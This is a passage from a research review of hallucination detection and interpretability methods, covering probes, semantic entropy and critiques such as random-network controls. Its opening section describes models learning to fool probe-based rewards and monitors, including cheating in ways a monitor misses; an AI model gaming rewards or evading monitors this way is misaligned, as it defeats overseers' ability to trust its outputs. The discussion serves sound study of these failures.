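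Prasad and colleagues block this route by computing the reward from a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text written by the model in training, and the probes read the copy's activations. Changes to the trained model's activations can therefore affect the reward only if they change the text.

The model can still learn to write text that scores well for the wrong reasons. For example, a confident and specific correction might get a good score from the probe even if it is false. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in models trained against monitors that read text. Penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so a monitor that works well early in training may be useless later. The probes in Goodfire's system read activations,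 but those activations depend entirely on the text, so the same pressure applies.

Prasad and colleagues argue that a large, flexible reward model can fit limited training data in many different ways, some of which the model being trained can exploit, while a small probe that relies on existing features has fewer ways to go wrong. They also multiply the probe's score by ratings for whether a response is legible and whether it is substantive and on topic, which makes it harder for the model to earn a high reward by writing something too vague to be false. But a small probe can still have blind spots, and reinforcement learning is good at finding them. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception.

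Hu and colleagues propose a different use for imperfect monitors. When a monitor detects cheating, their method confines what the model learns from that episode to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor missed, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors, and the cheating did not involve hallucination.

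A developer who uses a probe as a reward can check for this problem by sending a random sample of responses to a separate grader throughout training. If the probe's scores rise while the grader finds as many false statements as before, the model is learning to satisfy the probe. At the costs Prasad and colleagues report, having Gemini check one response in 90 would only about double the cost of grading.

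## The view that the signals show recall and not truth

A hallucination probe may detect how much information a model has stored about a subject, rather than whether the answer is true. Such a probe could score well and still miss any falsehood the model produces from that information.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* that a model answering from a strong but misleading association goes through the same internal process as a model recalling a fact, so its activations look much the same. They first made this argument in October 2025. A revised version, published in July 2026, has a more cautious title, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026).

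### Two wrong answers about Obama

Cheang and colleagues illustrate the argument with the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", which a model should complete with "Honolulu". A model that answers "Tokyo" has probably made little use of Obama's name. "Chicago" is a different kind of mistake, because the training text often links Obama with Chicago. The paper gives "Chicago" as the right ending for "Barack Obama studied in the city of". Obama actually taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere, but the example works equally well with "taught".

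The researchers call "Chicago" an associated hallucination, meaning a false answer the model produces through a learned association with the question's subject. They call "Tokyo" an unassociated hallucination.

The argument builds on a 2023 account of factual recall by Mor Geva and colleagues, in which attention carries facts from the subject's name to the last token of the prompt, much as in Gemma 2. Cheang and colleagues suspected that the model produces "Chicago" by the same process as "Honolulu". A check for known names wouldn't distinguish the two answers, because Obama's name is familiar whichever city the model picks.

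### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

To test this, the researchers took facts about people from Wikidata and turned them into 12,293 incomplete statements, such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". The facts covered only fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. The researchers left out places because "Honolulu", "Hawaii" and "the United States" could all be right, so the Obama prompt is only an illustration. Two open-weight models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, completed every statement.

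The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject. They blocked attention from the subject's name, so that later tokens could no longer pick up information from it, and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after. They measured the change by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the original list of probabilities and Q is the list after blocking, then

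JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The result is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they have no likely token in common. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.9 and all other answers together 0.1, and blocking Obama's name swaps the two probabilities. The divergence is then 0.53. If blocking only lowers the top answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the divergence is about 0.007.

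A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated if it was below.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16% of LLaMA's errors, but they were much more common for well-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues estimated popularity from monthly views of each person's Wikipedia page. For the least popular people, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most popular people, 14% of answers were associated hallucinations. People often ask chatbots about famous subjects, so these errors probably matter more in practice than their 16% share suggests.

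### What the activations look like

The researchers compared the three groups at several points along the route from the subject to the answer. At the subject's name, LLaMA's activations for associated hallucinations were on average about 99% as large as those for correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, they were about 96% as large in the first layer, and the gap grew towards the middle layers. The feed-forward weights in early layers also matched the activations for well-known subjects more closely, which suggests that the model had stored more about those subjects during training.

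At the last token of the prompt, the activations within each of the three groups had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in early layers, because little information about the subject had arrived yet. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, since each activation now carried information about a different person. For unassociated hallucinations it fell only to about 0.5. In those cases the model had little information about the subject, so it was in much the same state for every question of the same type and spread its probability over many plausible names.

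The silhouette coefficient measures how well two groups separate, with 1 for a clean separation and values near 0 for groups that overlap. In LLaMA, it was 0.40 for unassociated hallucinations and correct answers, but only 0.002 for associated hallucinations and correct answers. Cheang and colleagues also trained probes, because two groups can overlap heavily by this measure and still differ along one direction that a probe could find.

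### Detection and refusal

The researchers trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of one kind, then tested it on 200 of each. They also tried two detectors that use no activations, one based on the probability of the answer and the other on the popularity of the subject. The table shows the AUROC for LLaMA.

| What the detector uses | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
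| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every detector did well on unassociated hallucinations and poorly on associated ones. Mistral showed the same pattern, with the best probe scoring 0.92 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.63 on associated ones. Page views alone scored 0.87 on LLaMA's unassociated hallucinations, close to the probes, although they contain no information about what the model computed. A probe with a high AUROC on a typical set of questions may therefore be doing little more than distinguishing famous people from obscure ones.

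An average score can also hide the weakness. A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.69 on associated ones would score 0.89 on LLaMA's natural mixture of errors. A detector that flagged every unassociated hallucination and nothing else would catch 84% of LLaMA's errors, but 29% of the answers it did not flag would still be false. Cheang and colleagues recommend that researchers report the two kinds of error separately, and that developers check answers against outside sources as well as activations.

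The difference also limits refusal training, in which developers teach a model to decline questions that it would otherwise get wrong. The researchers trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The training gave no protection against associated hallucinations, because the model declined the questions that led to them about as often as it declined questions it could answer.

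Training on associated hallucinations instead did little better. The model declined 33% of new questions that lead to associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those that lead to unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues' explanation is that the activations for unassociated hallucinations share a pattern that a model can learn to respond to by declining, whereas those for associated hallucinations mostly reflect the subject of each question.

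### What the labels build in

Some of these results follow from how the researchers defined the groups. They called an error associated if blocking the subject changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer. This definition makes it unsurprising that associated hallucinations depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, and that attention to the subject doesn't distinguish the two.

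Cheang and colleagues offer behavioural evidence that uses answer consistency, rather than the blocking test, as its measure. They sampled five answers to each of 200 questions per group. Consistency separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.84, but the figure for associated ones was only about 0.62. This supports their account, though it isn't fully independent of the labels. Blocking the subject can change a model's output a lot if the model was confident in one answer, but much less if it had already spread its probability over many names. The labels therefore probably sort errors partly by confidence, and confident answers tend to be consistent.

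The activations at the subject's name are better evidence. They differ between the two kinds of error from the first layer, long before the model produces an answer, and they fit the link with popularity. The definition doesn't guarantee the last-token probe's weak result either. It rules out dependence on the subject as a sign of truth, but the probe could still have used any other pattern in thousands of activations.

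The probe's AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is still well above chance, so the paper's claim that associated hallucinations leave "no internal cues" goes too far. But the labels might also explain some of this result. Every associated hallucination lies above the threshold for dependence on the subject, while many correct answers lie below it, so a probe could beat chance by treating unusually strong dependence as a sign of error. A fairer test would compare associated hallucinations with correct answers that depend on the subject equally strongly.

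The experiments are also narrow. They cover two base models, without chat training, and short statements about people. The last-token probe used only the final layer, and in the researchers' analysis the "last token" is the end of the prompt, before the answer appears. A probe on the answer itself might have more information to use.

### Errors made with high certainty

Associated hallucinations resemble another kind of error that uncertainty-based detectors miss. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model can answer a question correctly but gives a confident wrong answer when the wording around the question changes.

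The researchers first found trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a big school project. In another, a student called Bob, who only needs to pass a test, tries to answer questions from a smarter student called Alice. The researchers kept the cases where the model now answered incorrectly and measured its certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

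To decide what counts as certain, they chose the threshold t that minimizes

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (correct answers with certainty below t)

using equal numbers of wrong and correct answers. This is the threshold at which certainty does its best job of separating the two groups. Even so, 10–40% of the wrong answers lay above it. Chat training seemed to make matters worse. About 20% of the wrong answers from the base version of Mistral had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the chat version had a probability of at least 0.9. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was as certain of its errors as one with 9 billion, or slightly more so.

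Any threshold leaves some errors on the wrong side, so these cases could have been noise. Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced confident errors in both the child version and the Alice and Bob version. For Llama on one set of trivia questions, the overlap was 27%, compared with 3.6% for equally sized random groups of errors. Something about particular questions evidently makes the model confidently wrong.

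A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, October 2025), showed that ordinary wording can also cause errors on questions a model knows. The researchers counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly six times out of six. They then added various instructions, including simple requests to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but gave the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Across models and instructions, 4–14% of known questions produced an error.

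These errors differ from associated hallucinations in that Simhi and colleagues selected questions that the model could answer correctly, whereas Cheang and colleagues never checked this. Some of LLaMA's associated hallucinations may be falsehoods that the model learned in training, with no correct answer stored anywhere in the network. A probe can't detect a conflict between an answer and a fact that the network doesn't contain, but if the network does contain the fact, its activations might show some trace of the conflict.

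The follow-up study provides some evidence of such a trace. The researchers added the average difference between activations for correct and wrong answers to 48 attention heads while the model ran. This corrected 13–21% of errors on known trivia questions, but only 5–7% of errors on questions the model had always got wrong. They also trained linear probes at the last token of the answer to separate errors on known questions from correct answers. Probes trained with one kind of instruction worked nearly as well with the others, losing less than 5%, although the instructions caused errors on largely different questions.

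Confident errors are therefore a serious problem for semantic entropy and similar methods, but less clearly one for probes. In the November 2025 version of their first paper, Simhi and colleagues report that a probe-based method reduced confident errors more than existing methods did. In *HACK*, probes trained on such cases had an advantage of only 1–5%.

### Whether probes read belief

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann make a more general objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They argue that even if a language model has something like beliefs, a probe that separates true statements from false ones may not be detecting those beliefs.

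Fame is only one of the properties a probe might detect instead of truth. Most true statements in a training set are also widely believed and likely to appear in an encyclopedia. Some statements are widely believed but false, such as "people use only a tenth of their brains". Researchers can add such statements to the training set, but they cannot list every other property that will still match the labels.

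Levinstein and Herrmann also tested existing probes, including the kind introduced by Azaria and Mitchell, and found that they often failed on simple negations. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France must reject "Paris is not the capital of France". But a probe that responds to the association between Paris and France could give the claim and its negation the same score, because both contain the same two names.

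Levinstein and Herrmann think it is an open empirical question whether language models have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text. Their objection does little to weaken the practical case for probes, but it matters when someone relies on a probe in conditions unlike those it was trained in, or takes a low score to mean that the model believes its answer.

### A signal from the question and a signal from the answer

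*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the view that probes detect only recall. It found that probes draw on information from the answer itself as well as from the relation between the question and the answer. The study, presented at the language-processing conference ACL 2026, covers twelve models and four sets of questions.

Luo and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's reply was correct, using activations in or around the reply. They then used attention knockout, which sets chosen attention weights to zero. In the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the key tokens are "South Carolina" and "capital", and in the reply the key token is "Columbia". For a probe at layer 20, the researchers blocked all attention from later tokens to "South Carolina" and "capital" in layers 1 to 20, and ran the probe again.

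For some answers, the probe's verdict flipped between "correct" and "hallucinated". The researchers call these answers question-anchored, because the verdict depended on information from the question. The verdict stayed the same for the others, which they call answer-anchored. Blocking randomly chosen words in the question had much less effect.

Because the researchers sorted the answers by whether the verdict flipped, the grouping guarantees part of the result, as in Cheang and colleagues' study. The researchers therefore ran two further tests. The first, token patching, used only correct answers. They replaced the question's subject with one from another question and left the answer unchanged. If "Kenya" replaces "South Carolina", for example, "Columbia" becomes wrong, and a probe that compares the question with the answer should change its verdict. Verdicts flipped far more often for question-anchored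 answers than for answer-anchored ones, and replacing random words again had less effect.

In the other test, they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's scores changed a lot for question-anchored answers but barely changed for answer-anchored ones. The information behind the answer-anchored scores must therefore have come from the text of the answer and whatever the model computes when processing it.

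Luo and colleagues used this finding to improve detection. They trained one probe for each group and another classifier to estimate the probability π that an answer is question-anchored. The combined score is

p = π × (question-anchored probe's score) + (1 − π) × (answer-anchored probe's score)

They also tried adjusting how much attention the answer pays to the question, depending on π. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3-8B.

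| | Ordinary probe | Combined probes | Adjusted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The gains suggest that the distinction is real and useful. The paper also describes the model as aware of which pathway it uses, but it shows only that a classifier can predict the pathway from the model's activations, which doesn't require awareness.

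### Whether the answer's own signal catches "Chicago"

Luo and colleagues did not test associated hallucinations separately, but their results give some reason to doubt that the signal from the answer would help detect them. Answer-anchored cases mostly involved less popular subjects, and the models got them right less often, while associated hallucinations mostly involve popular subjects. The signal from the answer therefore seems most common among the errors that existing probes already catch well.

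For short answers, any useful signal has to involve the question, because the same answer can be right for one question and wrong for another. "Chicago" is wrong as Obama's birthplace but right as the city where he taught law. If the model replies only "Chicago" in both cases, no signal that comes from the answer's text alone can separate them. A longer reply might help if it includes a hesitant phrase or an invented detail.

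The signal from the question looks more promising because the patching test shows that it responds when the subject and the answer don't match. But replacing "South Carolina" with a subject from an unrelated question usually creates an obvious mismatch, more like Obama and Tokyo than Obama and Chicago, so a probe could pass this test by detecting only whether the subject and the answer are associated.

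A better test would keep the subject and the answer and change only the relation between them. Researchers could take questions to which "Chicago" is the right answer, replace "taught law" with "was born", and see whether the probe's output changes from true to false. If it did, the probe would be detecting more than association. They could also test whether Luo and colleagues' probes, which use activations at the answer, can distinguish Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations from correct answers that depend equally strongly on their subjects. A score well above 0.69 would be good evidence that activations contain information about truth that Cheang and colleagues' probes did not detect.

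## The view that the explanations cannot yet be trusted

If accounts of a model's internals are unreliable in general, it matters less whether a probe detects truth or only association. Some critics doubt that networks have explanations short enough for people to use. Others have found that the standard methods also seem to explain networks that have learned nothing, or that many conflicting explanations of the same network can meet their criteria.

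### Too complex to explain

In the essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that language models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by countless weak connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere.

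An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind, less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott reason that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They also argue that a summary short enough to read will leave out rare cases, which are often the risky ones. For example, an explanation of how a model recalls facts could be right for nearly every question and still be wrong for the few where the model invents an answer.

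*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a similar view, that faithful explanations become more complex as systems do, until the explanations are useless to people.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Saliency maps barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but it responded to quite different sentences in another dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled a single task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been close to zero and that the field should get fewer resources.

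The argument from size is strongest against the goal of explaining a whole model. "It finds the state, then the state's capital" is a short explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas prompt, but it couldn't replace the model's weights, because it leaves out which cities are in which states and what the fifty capitals are. So a short account of how a model reaches an answer doesn't imply that the model could have been small.

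Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and they require these explanations to be causal and falsifiable. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also reports progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the network. Neither reply shows that explanations stay short in difficult cases.

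Hendrycks and Hiscott's verdict on mechanistic interpretability's record is somewhat harsh, because they count saliency maps, a rival approach, against it. Amodei, whose April 2025 essay they were answering, cites research in which interpretability helped people understand patterns that AI had found in DNA and protein data. But DeepMind's interpretability team later cited disappointing progress as a reason for changing direction, so some researchers in the field share the complaint.

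Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens them, for instance to make a model more honest. This is close to probing and steering, so their argument does little to weaken the case for a readable warning signal. They suggest that Amodei's "MRI for AI" fits their approach better than his, since an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron. Brain scans can also mislead, and one notorious example has given its name to a statistical criticism of interpretability as a whole, including representation engineering.

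### The dead salmon

*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* describes how Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A standard analysis found a cluster of active points in the salmon's brain cavity. Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* recounts how bloggers seized on the conference poster that reported this result.

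The cause was the number of tests. A typical scan divides its volume into about 130,000 small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one for activity. Bennett and colleagues used a threshold of p < 0.001, which gives an inactive voxel less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. With 130,000 inactive voxels, about 130 would pass by chance. The researchers also required at least three active voxels side by side, which removes many false alarms but not all. When they used methods that correct for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. In 2008, only 74% of the relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* reported using such a correction.

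In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) use the term "dead salmon" for a plausible explanation of a randomly initialized network. Such a network has learned nothing, so an explanation that credits it with learned concepts must be a false discovery. The paper collects examples involving saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods. It also cites a proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues that some intervention-based methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can find a match in a random network.

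Random networks can produce such results because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. The words "wonderful" and "awful" still lead to different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with favourable film reviews.

Méloux and colleagues tested this with BERT. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews, using the activations at each layer, and repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. They then calculated

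p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random copies. If 4 of the 100 copies matched the real network, p would be 5/101, or just under 0.05. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing. But none of the layers differed significantly from the random copies, although the later ones showed an upward trend.

Other properties, such as location, passed the test. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model, then compared the results with a control that kept the trained token embeddings (the starting list of numbers for each token) but had randomized layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. By the end of the network, the random layers had lowered this to about 38% and the trained layers had raised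 it slightly, a difference well beyond chance. The trained layers evidently add some geographical information, but much of what a probe detects is already in the embeddings.

This control would also be useful for hallucination probes. Suppose a probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on a trained model and 0.80 on a randomized copy given the same answers. Most of its advantage over guessing would then come from the wording of the questions and answers, not from anything the model had learned to compute.

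### Readable features in random networks

A sparse autoencoder can also find easily described features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. It often did about as well with features from the randomized copies as with those from the trained models, especially when the models were larger.

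The features did, however, differ in how many different tokens activated them. In the randomized copies, many were active on only one token or a few, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts. A readable label is therefore not enough to show that a feature reflects learning, but the range of tokens that activate it gives some indication.

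In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used activations from the trained Gemma 2 2B but fixed or restricted parts of the autoencoder at random values, so that it could not freely learn its features. These restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones on four common measures.

| | Ordinary autoencoder | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
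| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single features and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the restricted designs is less random than it sounds, because it lets each feature's direction turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which leaves plenty of room to learn. Even so, a good score on these measures isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

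Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check directly which ones the autoencoders recovered. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while reconstructing about 71% of the variation. The fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common features, which lends some support to Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about rare cases.

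The result for targeted edits is a problem for defenders of interpretability, who usually answer such criticism by citing interventions. A successful edit shows that changing certain directions affects the output, but not that the network uses those directions as its units of computation. The Dallas experiment depends only on the first claim. Replacing "Texas" with "California" produced "Sacramento", the one word the explanation predicted. A randomly initialized network could not pass this test, because it can't name capitals.

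### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation like the result of a clinical trial, as an estimate from limited data that needs a margin of error and a comparison with stated alternatives. The researcher first decides which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation to consider and how to measure mistakes. The error of an explanation e is then

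L(e) = average over the questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's prediction for q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Many of the questions are about interventions, such as what the model will write if someone replaces the "Texas" features with those for another state.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 such replacements and the two-step explanation correctly predicts the output in 18. That is a 90% success rate, but with only 20 trials the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 97%. The researcher should also test a rival explanation, such as the idea that "Austin" comes directly from "Dallas". This rival predicts "Austin" every time, so it can be right in at most the two cases where the two-step explanation was wrong.

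On this view, an explanation can fail because the researcher collected too little data, because no candidate explanation fits, because several fit equally well, or because the test doesn't match the claim. More data solves only the first problem. An example of the last is showing that a probe can find some information in a model and then claiming that the model uses it.

The controls can take little compute. Twenty random copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, and researchers can often create them without retraining anything, for instance by rotating the activations at random or shuffling the probe's labels. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from these controls, since it is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

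Someone who only wants a working detector might not care about these problems as long as it catches errors. Méloux and colleagues respond that a test of usefulness can also produce spurious findings, or "dead salmons", if it lacks a control. That goes slightly too far for hallucination detection, because a probe that accurately flags false statements in fresh answers is useful whatever it detects. But if a probe worked equally well on a randomized copy of the model, a company could probably use a cheaper classifier that reads only the text.

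### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues trace many of these failures to a lack of identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one the evidence allows. They illustrate the problem with a network whose single input, X, is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output, Y, is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so Y always equals X.

A common way to test a proposed circuit is to set every unit outside it to 0 and check whether the output stays the same.

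| | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full network** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns rule out only the empty circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit can't decide between A alone and B alone, because they are the same size and play identical roles. The last two columns rule out both single-unit circuits, and only the circuit with A and B gets every column right. For example, if someone sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it ignores A.

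The example also shows how switching off one part at a time can mislead. Turning off A changes nothing, because B still supplies the answer, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that A has no effect on the output. Real models have this kind of redundancy, such as the two routes to "Austin" in the Dallas prompt.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, an earlier paper by the same group (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), reports some 45,500 candidate explanations for one small network. The researchers trained the network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they found on average about 536 ways to assign logical operations such as AND and OR to the neurons that were consistent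 with the neurons' activations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that implement it. The method uses activation patching to check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried just two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

The circuit method found a median of 38 explanations in networks with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to about four tasks.

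The totals overstate how much some of these explanations differ. In one of the paper's examples, two explanations use the same two neurons, but a neuron that means "both inputs are 1" in one explanation means "not both inputs are 1" in the other. The neuron carries the same information either way. Other explanations place the same operation in different neurons, which is a real disagreement about where the computation happens.

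These networks are also tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

How much this matters depends on the question. In all three circuits that pass the ordinary test in the network with A and B, the output depends on X. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether an answer came from a supplied document may not need to know which of several routes carried the information. But if the question is whether the model worked out "Austin" through "Texas" or had memorized it, the competing circuits imply different answers. Further interventions can rule some of them out, though in a large network researchers may not know which interventions would do so.

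### Judging the answers instead

People who distrust explanations of a model's internals can still check its answers for signs of hallucination. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed it to catch confabulations. For example, when asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model might answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, on one attempt and KRAS G12D on another.

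Suppose a user asks where an obscure composer was born, and the software samples ten answers. A second language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Leipzig" and "She was born in Leipzig" therefore go together. If the ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the entropy is

−Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group.

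| Birthplace given | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Dresden | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Halle | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1.0** | **0.90** |

The result is about 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The score would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all had different meanings. Whether 0.90 is high enough to flag depends on the threshold, which the developer can set by comparing scores for right and wrong answers to questions with known answers.

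Grouping by meaning matters because a model can express one fact in many ways. If the software counted every distinct sentence separately, ten wordings of "Leipzig" would score 2.30 and look like guesswork. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the wording. But the grouping can be too strict. When a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in some attempts and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different answers and raised a false alarm.

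This version needs only the model's text, so it works on commercial models whose activations are not public. To handle longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split each biography written by GPT-4 into claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. The extra computation grows with the number of claims.

Semantic entropy scores the question and not the particular answer that a user sees. The composer's birthplace gets 0.90 whether the chatbot replies "Leipzig" or "Halle". *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a check that scores the answer itself by how often its words appear in other sampled answers. Its basic formula is

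p(word) = (count + 1) / (total words + number of different words)

where the counts include the answer under test. With the ten samples above reduced to single words, "Leipzig" gets (7 + 1)/(11 + 3), or 0.57, and "Halle" gets (2 + 1)/(11 + 3), or 0.21. The check would therefore treat "Halle" as more suspicious.

### Errors that repetition misses

Both methods treat agreement as a sign that an answer is reliable. If all ten sampled answers give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, they form one group with p = 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers of "Honolulu" would also score 0. Sampling a hundred more answers wouldn't help, because they would come from the same weights and probably repeat the same association.

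Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, excluding errors learned from false training data, lies rewarded in training and systematic failures of reasoning, all of which can be consistent. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* makes a similar point about model-written explanations, which can be confident, with low entropy, and still invalid. Semantic entropy thus has much the same weakness as the probes that Cheang and colleagues tested, which also did poorly on associated hallucinations.

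Checking an answer against a source can catch such errors because the evidence comes from outside the model. A reliable biography of Obama contradicts "Chicago" however often the model repeats it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends a related method, retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant passages in an approved collection and the model bases its answer on them. This reduces unsupported claims, shows the reader where a statement came from and makes it easier for the model to decline to answer when the collection has no evidence. The review also describes having the model check its own facts before finalizing an answer, but this is a weaker safeguard against consistent errors because the model may repeat the mistake when it checks.

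Checking answers against sources also produces errors, as Obeso and colleagues found when they tested their labeling system. A source can be wrong or out of date, and many answers have no source to consult. Someone usually has to redo a new ten-step calculation to check it.

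## Whether single neurons carry readable meaning

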